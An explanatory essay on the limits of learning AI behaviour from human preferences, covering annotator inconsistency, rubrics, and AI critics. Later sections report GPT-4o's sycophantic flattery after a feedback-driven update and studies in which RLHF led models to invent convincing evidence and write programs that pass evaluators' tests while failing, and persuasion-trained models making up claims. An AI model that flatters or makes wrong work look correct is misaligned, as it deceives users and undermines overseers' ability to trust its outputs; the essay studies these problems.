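If a person's scores were fixed, they would usually make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

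These results don't rule out fixed scores. Someone who picks the answer she prefers 80% of the time will agree with herself in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases when she repeats a comparison. This calculation is rough because people could also call two answers about equal. The formula also predicts more reversals when the preference is slight. So the results fit either a stable preference with a lot of random error or a preference formed on the day.

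*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reports answers that are harder to explain as random error. In one exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One person rated this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a *non-attitude*, meaning one given by somebody who has no opinion but has to respond. The term comes from research on opinion polls. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that some people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

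In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases in which the same person had rated two requests that meant the same thing. In 17% of these cases, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

These were ratings, though, and Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. They are more worried about questions of value, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, where people may have to form an opinion on the spot.

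### Do the errors cancel out?

Random errors matter less as the number of comparisons grows because they offset one another, but errors that mostly go in the same direction don't. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such a bias in the harm ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

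Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent people tend to be too permissive. But someone who gives almost every request 100 will look both severe and perfectly consistent, so part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness could come from how people use the scale. They also say that nobody yet knows whether leaving out inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a version of the card trick on 50 people who were comparing chatbot answers, and they missed 91% of the 200 switches. This means that a company can't rely on annotators to catch a mix-up when it shows them their choices again. The result doesn't show that the recorded choices are wrong, because an annotation program normally records a choice as soon as the person clicks.

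Wu also tested how much damage wrong choices do, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Wu reversed some of the labels and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Wu had to reverse about 16% of the labels for a small model, and 33% for a larger one, to halve the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. Reward models can therefore tolerate quite a few random mistakes.

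Their accuracy is a poor warning sign, however, because it hardly changes while the gaps shrink. When Wu reversed half of the labels, which leaves no information in them, the answer the model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random. Yet the top score rose as the number of answers increased. The scores largely tracked the length of the answers.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores erased nearly all the model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. People are most likely to mislabel close pairs, but even someone guessing would get half of them right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. Real annotators would do this much harm only if they shared a bias, such as picking the longer answer whenever they couldn't decide.

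### One score for many people

Annotators often disagree. In *HelpSteer2*, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs of chatbot answers, three to five people judged each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the annotators preferred different answers in 24% of cases, even after excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

Some of this could be ordinary error. If three people shared exactly the same taste and each slipped 10% of the time, they would split in 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27% of cases. Slips should be rarer when people feel strongly, so differences in taste probably explain some of the disagreement too, but the 24% can't show how much. It helps to compare how often people agree with each other and how often they agree with themselves:

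| Whose judgements | How often they matched |
|---|---|
| The same person's, on the same chatbot answers three days apart | 68% |
| Researchers' and annotators', on chatbot answers in HH-RLHF | 63% |
| Two people's, on phone screens | 62% |
| Those of Wu's participants and the existing HH-RLHF labels | 56% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement. The figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to contradict their own earlier choices nearly as often as they disagree with strangers. To find out whether its annotators had different tastes, a company would have to give some of them the same pairs twice. Otherwise it might build a separate model for each group when the disagreement came from guessing.

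People may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one person, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each of them could be consistent, so showing them the same pairs again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Someone would have to ask them what they thought "helpful" meant.

When people have different tastes, the reward model combines them by a rule that nobody may have chosen. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this rule amounts to the Borda count, a voting system in which an option does well by beating many others. Suppose three illustrators rank three emails A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If each person compares every pair once, A wins six comparisons, B wins seven and C wins two. The model gives B the highest score,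 even though most of the illustrators prefer A to both B and C. If the dataset hadn't included C, A would have come first, so the order of two emails can depend on which others happen to be in the dataset.

### What a short clip leaves out

A program can learn from comparisons only about qualities that the person can see. The original reward formulas for the simulated robots included a penalty for large torques, which are strong twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it because torque isn't visible in a video. A real robot trained on such clips might move gracefully but wear out its motors, and more comparisons wouldn't correct this.

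Clips can also be too short to understand. In the video game Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that one or two seconds of that game are confusing. Longer clips give people more context but take longer to judge. With text, a person can read the whole answer and still prefer a wrong one because it sounds right.

### Adding a demonstration

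Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that people can't demonstrate, but people can demonstrate many tasks at least roughly. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) combines demonstrations with comparisons to teach a robot arm. The person first guides the arm through the task a few times. The robot uses these demonstrations to roughly estimate how much the person cares about each of several features of the movement, which the researchers have listed in advance. It then shows the person different movements and uses their choices to refine the estimate.

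A choice between two movements gives the robot at most one bit of information. A demonstration can give it much more, but can also mislead it. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that only copied its owner would then be too aggressive for her, and she could correct this by choosing a cautious way of joining a motorway over a bold one.

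The robot also has to ask questions that people can answer. If the owner's ideal speed for merging could be anything from 20 to 30 miles an hour, asking her to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would divide the possibilities in half, but she couldn't tell the difference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore chose questions that were informative and easy to answer. In simulations and two studies with people, they found that the robot learned more efficiently from demonstrations followed by comparisons than from either alone. They also proved, within their mathematical model, that starting with the demonstrations is best. This order resembles starting with a brief and then showing drafts, though the method relies on somebody having listed the right features.

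Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, used one video of a backflip, either by another simulated robot or by a person on YouTube, to teach the same one-legged robot to do one. People watched a third of a second of the video beside the robot's attempt and rated from 1 to 5 how similar the two looked. Gandhi and colleagues report that this worked with both videos. Because the video served as the specification, people only had to judge resemblance and didn't need an opinion about what makes a good backflip.

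### Putting the criteria back in writing

For text, researchers can add a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The illustrator's rubric might have three criteria: the email thanks the publisher only once (weight 1), offers specific times (weight 2) and contains no exclamation marks (weight 1). A draft that thanks him twice but meets the other two criteria scores 3/4.

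These scores show which draft is better, but *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that knowing the better draft doesn't show which criteria it met. Each draft could meet any of eight combinations of the three criteria, which gives 64 possibilities for the pair. The first draft wins in 25 of them, and someone who knows only that it won can't tell which of the 25 is true.

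People may also find it easier to judge answers on specific criteria than overall. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that which answer better follows a given principle can be a far more objective question than which answer is better overall. Two people with different tastes could agree on which email has fewer exclamation marks, but they would still have to agree on how much exclamation marks matter.

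Writing a rubric raises the baker's problem again, because somebody has to know the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a strong language model writes a separate rubric for each question with the help of a reference answer. The paper reports clear improvements in medicine and science. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every question worked less well, because the list missed what particular questions needed. The logo brief "warm but not old-fashioned" is too general in the same way.

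Other researchers infer the rubric from people's choices. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which covers generated images among other things, a model writes criteria that would explain why somebody preferred one output to another. The system then checks whether the criteria lead to the same choice, and rewrites or discards them if they don't. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubric together with the model that applies it, and rewards both when the verdict matches the human one. *C2* (2026) also trains the judging model to recognise rubrics that would mislead it.

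A rubric that predicts a choice may not contain the real reason for it. The passers-by who preferred the right-most stockings could have explained their choice by the quality of the knit, and a rubric about knitting would have passed the check for that one pair. Checking the rubric against many pairs would help. But if people's choices lean towards longer answers, a rubric that rewards length will still usually pass, because researchers check it against those same choices.

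In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the rubric grows during training, much as the people who graded a model's outputs changed their rules as they went along. The system starts with criteria that people wrote, compares answers from the model as it learns, and adds criteria for mistakes or strengths that the original list missed. Models trained this way scored up to 8 percentage points higher on tests of general ability and scientific knowledge than models trained on the human-written criteria alone.

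That result is one of the few direct comparisons, and 8 points is its best case. It shows that looking at outputs can improve a written specification, but not whether a good rubric beats a large set of human choices, because both methods used a rubric. The robot-arm study tested each source alone and found that combining them worked best. The phone-screen study, in which comparisons improved on a written profile, is consistent with that finding.

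### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a reward model that predicted everybody's choices perfectly could be the wrong thing to train an AI system on. They call the usual view *preferentist* because it holds that preferences adequately represent what people value and that AI systems should satisfy those preferences.

In their view, people form preferences from their values and reasons, so the values matter more than the preferences. The illustrator may dislike an eager email because she wants the publisher to take her seriously, but she may want as much warmth as possible when she writes to a friend in hospital. A model that had learned only that she prefers less eager emails would get the message to her friend wrong.

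Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people sometimes have no preference between two options because each serves a different value, and that some preferences shouldn't count. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories, but adding up their answers ignores the claims of the copyright holders. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can satisfy people by changing what they want. If we measure only how satisfied they are, we can't distinguish such a system from one that respects their wishes.

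Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone it affects should have a say in these standards. A good assistant would respect the illustrator's values, admit when it didn't know what she wanted, and refuse to help her harm the publisher.

They concede that learning a single score is reasonable for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. They also concede that RLHF often works in the way they recommend, whatever its users call it. An annotator who says which answer is more helpful or less harmful is usually applying a standard rather than saying which answer she would enjoy. So they can accept her comparisons as evidence about the standard, but they object to treating the comparisons as the goal.

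*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that negotiated standards would probably not be enough, because people can have coherent preferences that damage their society and would bring these to the negotiation. It proposes that developers set a minimum standard that no system may violate and leave people free to differ on anything beyond it.

Defenders of preference learning reply that comparisons don't need a theory of the ideal answer. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) draws on a debate in political philosophy. John Rawls thought we should first work out what a perfectly just society would be like, while Amartya Sen and others thought we can identify and reduce injustices without doing so. Pattison puts RLHF on Sen's side, because people say which of two answers is better and developers improve the model step by step. In a 2026 article in *Philosophy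 & Technology*, Pattison argues that the lack of fixed principles is an advantage when people disagree and circumstances change.

The baker improved her logo without ever describing a perfect one, but her approval settled whether a draft was an improvement. If annotators prefer an answer because it is longer, small steps towards what they prefer may not be progress. Pattison's argument works best for obvious harms such as hate speech, which people can often identify without agreeing on much else.

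*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that role-based standards run into hard choices too. A good assistant should be honest and kind, for example, and there may be no fact about which matters more when someone asks for an opinion of their bad novel. The paper also says preference-based methods are likely to stay important, partly because there is so much data on people's behaviour. But it accepts that comparisons are unreliable when choices are hard, since somebody who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may not prefer Lisbon. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they couldn't compare two clips and then left those pairs out, but this works only if people can tell a hard choice from one they are just unsure about.

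In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Bridgers argues that somebody has to check with people whether a system acts in line with their values, because nothing is a human value unless people hold it. She adds that this should probably involve more than asking them what they prefer.

How much the objection matters depends on why a developer is asking people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to more answers than the designers could read, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide. An annotator applying the designers' guidelines can misread them, and one giving evidence can be mistaken. But two people with authority over their own emails can make opposite choices without either being wrong, and averaging their choices would serve neither.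 The baker has that authority over her logo. If she and a hundred other bakers compare two pages of allergy advice, they can at most provide evidence about which page is easier to understand, and somebody who knows about allergies still has to check that the advice is correct.

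## When does liking an artefact on sight mislead?

A baker can see at a glance that a page of allergy advice is clear and friendly, but not whether it will steer a customer with a nut allergy towards the wrong loaf. Economists have terms for this difference. Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from those she discovers only by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. A product is a *search good* if she can inspect most of what matters beforehand, and an *experience good* if she has to use it to find out. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence* qualities, which a buyer may never be able to judge. A patient, for example, may never learn whether he needed his appendix out, because he feels much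 the same either way.

A poster is close to a pure search good because people buy it to look at. A first look can still mislead, as it did for the women who gave reasons and were less pleased with their posters a few weeks later.

A chair is more of an experience good, since two minutes in a shop won't show how it feels after an afternoon. People also compare chairs side by side in the shop but then live with only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued that this change leads people to mispredict how they will feel, as Anvari, Olsen and colleagues describe in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The baker might pay extra for the slightly softer of two chairs and then never think about the softness again because there is no other chair to compare it with.

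A program's security is a credence quality for most people. The baker could run her ordering page for years without learning that a security hole lets strangers read her customers' addresses. By contrast, she sees the colours at once, and within a week of orders she will know whether customers can find the "Order" button. Her first impression is good evidence about the colours, weak evidence about the button and almost no evidence about the page's security.

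### The best-looking of ten

Picking the best of several drafts adds a further error, even if the baker judges each draft without bias. Suppose a draft's true worth is how satisfied she would be after a year of using it, and that worth is normally distributed across drafts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her first impression of a draft is its true worth plus an independent, normally distributed error, which also has a standard deviation of 1.

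The variance of her impressions is the sum of the variances of worth and error, 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of ten drafts scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. Worth and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the draft is worth about 1.1.

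| Drafts she looks at | How good her pick looks | What it is worth | What the best draft is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The more drafts someone chooses from, the more her favourite will seem better than it is, because a draft needs more luck to come top of a larger pile. If there are only two drafts, her favourite may simply be the better one, but among a thousand, many will be good, so her favourite is usually one that she also happened to overrate.

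She still gains from looking at more drafts, since her pick from a hundred is worth more than her pick from ten, but the gain depends on how well she can judge their worth. If the standard deviation of her errors were 3 instead of 1, worth would account for only a tenth of the variance in her impressions. The best-looking of ten drafts would score 4.9 but be worth 0.5. For a quality she can't see at all, her pick would be no better than a random draft, however many she looked at.

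More drafts can make the result worse if some have a feature that appeals on sight but has no lasting value. Suppose one draft in 50 has a glossy effect, and the baker always picks a draft with the effect if there is one. The chance that she sees at least one is 18% with ten drafts and 87% with a hundred. The average value of her pick then falls from about 0.9 with ten drafts to about 0.6 with a hundred.

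### Drafts that never run out

An image generator will let the baker look at a thousand logos, and she can always ask for one more, which may affect how she feels about the one she picks. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied reversible choices using a photography course for 64 Harvard students. Each student took 12 photographs of things that mattered to them at the university and made large prints of two. The experimenter then asked them to give up one print for the project's files in England. She told some students that she would post it right away, so their choice was final. She told the others that she would keep it for a few days and phone them before posting it, in case they wanted to swap.

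About half of the students predicted how they would feel about the two prints a few days later, and they expected that being able to swap would make no difference. The others reported how they actually felt. Compared with those who could swap, those who couldn't came to prefer the print they had kept by a wider margin than before (p = 0.03). After about 11 days, when nobody could swap any more, the difference remained, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.06). Only one student had asked to swap.

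Gilbert and Ebert think that people start to make the best of a thing once they are stuck with it. Someone who can still return a small sports car keeps wondering whether it is too small, while someone who can't decides that it feels like a space capsule.

The result comes from 25 students, after the researchers excluded one who swapped and six who answered too late. The students also knew whether their choice was final before they made it, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert had 60 other students rank nine art posters and choose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The students learned only after choosing whether they could exchange their poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, only those who couldn't exchange it ranked it higher than before. The problem that Chen and Risen found in studies of choice doesn't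 explain this difference, because it would affect both groups alike. Yet when the researchers described the two versions of the experiment to other people, most preferred the one that allowed an exchange.

Frey, Kumpf and colleagues (1984), in *Re-evaluation of decision alternatives dependent upon the reversibility of a decision*, had already found that people's ratings of two options shifted more as time passed after a final choice, and less after a reversible one. *Keeping one's options open* reports that a reversible decision takes up some of people's working memory and leaves them with more regret. The review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016) concluded that earlier research had "unequivocally" found lower satisfaction with reversible decisions.

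That is probably too strong. Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster experiment with 258 students, according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* reports that people who usually settle for something good enough were happier with a final choice, while those who look for the best possible option were happier when they could change it. *Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) reports two studies in which being able to reverse a decision did less harm when people chose by taste than when they chose by quality. A logo is largely a matter of taste, so the effect on the baker may be small. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the photography course.

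None of these experiments offered people an endless supply of new options. The students could swap their print for only one other, which they had already seen. A program that can always draw another logo might unsettle the baker more, because she can imagine that the next one will be perfect, or less, because she has no particular alternative to regret passing up. If she tends to settle for good enough, she could decide beforehand to look at 20 logos, save the one she likes best and close the program. She may then be happier with the logo, though it will be no better. Being able to change the ordering page matters more than liking it slightly more, because its faults turn up in use.

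### What the thumbs-up buttons rewarded

Chatbots collect first impressions from a huge number of users through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

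OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This early assessment doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to include the ratings at all.

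A user who asks whether to quit her job can tell at once that she enjoys being told she is right. She can find out whether the advice was good only after acting on it, if at all, and she won't go back months later to change her thumbs-up. A forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

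Before the release, a small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, so they too were recognising something they couldn't specify. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later said this was the wrong call. The testers' unease deserved more weight than it got, but we can't tell from one case how often such unease is right, since the testers may also have had doubts about updates that turned out well.

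### Approval without correctness

A wrong answer that looks right is harder to catch than flattery, which is fairly easy to notice once someone mentions it, and training on approval could produce more of these wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks where they could check the answers independently. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. For each task, people judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

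| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | Wrong outputs people accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with rewards based on people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with rewards based on people's general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with rewards for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

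Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The last two columns include only cases the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't depend on which questions it learned to answer.

The untrained model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves. After training, the model argued more consistently and invented evidence that people found more convincing, such as statistics. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running three to five tests of their own, and the programs could pass them all. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator had thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

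Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding outputs that were actually correct. These models improved, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the damage came from a reward that reflected people's weaknesses in judging outputs, and this kind of training doesn't have to make mistakes more convincing.

The models were small even for 2024, and three minutes isn't enough to read a passage of about 5,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words). People with more time would presumably accept fewer wrong answers. The reward for programs came from a formula that Wen and colleagues designed to imitate how people check code. The experiment shows that convincing mistakes can arise under fairly ordinary conditions, but not how common they are in the chatbots people use now.

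More recent studies concern persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a receiver's beliefs. In one test with stubborn receivers, a model made about one invented claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. That reward is a more direct incentive to mislead than a thumbs-up button, and the count doesn't show whether people would have believed the claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that assistants could talk people into false answers in short conversations, and found no evidence that they were more persuasive when arguing for true ones. Assistants that had been helpful earlier persuaded people more. The study didn't compare models before and after training, but it suggests that people can't count on false arguments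 feeling weaker than true ones.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Training on human judgements makes most sense if people can judge work they couldn't have produced. Supporters think they usually can. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but anyone can check. He also mentions Instagram, which took engineers years to build, though people can quickly see whether the site works. Jan Leike, who worked on the backflip experiment, states the principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation.

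John Wentworth, who writes about AI safety, suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that his main difference with Paul Christiano is over how easy it is to check solutions. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost any task, because they can send back bad work. Wentworth thinks it isn't. He expects the ordinary goods in his house to have faults he never noticed when he bought them. A chair may be bad for his back, for instance. Buyers reward manufacturers for the qualities they can check, so those are the ones that improve.

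He also has an argument from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that just prints "hello", but no general method can determine for every program whether it will stop, so judging is impossible here even though producing is trivial. Sudoku belongs to NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy it is to check a solution. Judging is therefore no harder than producing for those problems, but this can't be assumed of other tasks.

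If the baker asks for a program that stops and gets one she can't understand, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. This works well against honest confusion. But if the programmer is trying to get approval for bad work, or if training has favoured whatever gets approval, the program she receives may look obviously fine and still be faulty. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment came close to this, since they passed the tests people used to judge them.

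A better reply from supporters is that finding a fault and confirming it are different tasks. A programmer may need weeks to find a security hole in a large program, because it could be anywhere. Once somebody points to a line and explains how to exploit it, he may need only minutes to confirm the hole. Leike's own example is a second model that flags possible bugs for the person checking the first model's code. On this view, people don't need to notice every fault themselves, as long as they can judge whether the faults reported to them are real.

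Critics doubt that people can always see a fault once it has been explained to them. Juries hear each side point out the flaws in the other's case and still sometimes reach wrong verdicts. If some faults remain hard to see even after an explanation, people would rarely find out about them, so a lack of known examples proves little. Supporters answer that people can look for such faults in cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows the explanation.

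The sudoku and the stopping program are extreme cases, and most requests are more like choosing a fridge. The buyer can check the price and the size, but "a good fridge" isn't a precise condition anyone could check. For the parts of a task she can inspect, her judgement can guide work she couldn't do herself. For the rest, the argument depends on whether people recognise faults that someone else has found, which researchers have tested.

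### Having a model point out the faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people wrote misleading answers, each usually with one particular flaw, and described that flaw. Other people then looked for problems in the answers, and found the intended flaw 45% of the time when they could read a language model's critiques and 27% of the time when they couldn't. The critiques didn't noticeably make them accept more bad objections. The people who wrote the answers considered 71% of the objections raised with the critiques valid, and 73% of those raised without them.

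The critiques helped, but people still missed the intended flaw more than half the time. The test also used flaws that somebody had planted and could describe, and these may differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used human ratings to train a model, CriticGPT, to critique programs that ChatGPT had written. A critic trained on approval could learn to make its complaints convincing instead of correct. To guard against this, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into most of the programs, so that raters knew of at least one real fault to look for.

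CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without its help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and made fewer false or trivial criticisms than CriticGPT alone.

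McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that someone had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, they asked people to look at the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of this difference arises because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some may also have agreed because the critique sounded convincing. Still, many of these answers must have had faults that the first person missed.

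Longer critiques catch more bugs but contain more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best. They didn't test whether models trained with the help of critiques are better, and they warn that critics could add consistent biases of their own. Most of the evidence is about faults in answers and code. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) found a model's critiques of academic papers hardly insightful, but the study looked for ideas that could inspire research and didn't test whether the model could find mistakes.

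A critique is most useful to the baker if she can check it without being an expert. She can't judge the security of her ordering page, but if a critic tells her that anyone can see another customer's address by changing the order number at the top of the screen, she can change the number and look. If the critic finds nothing, she has some reason to feel safer. How much depends on how often the critic finds faults that exist, which she would have to learn from someone who has tested it on programs with known faults.
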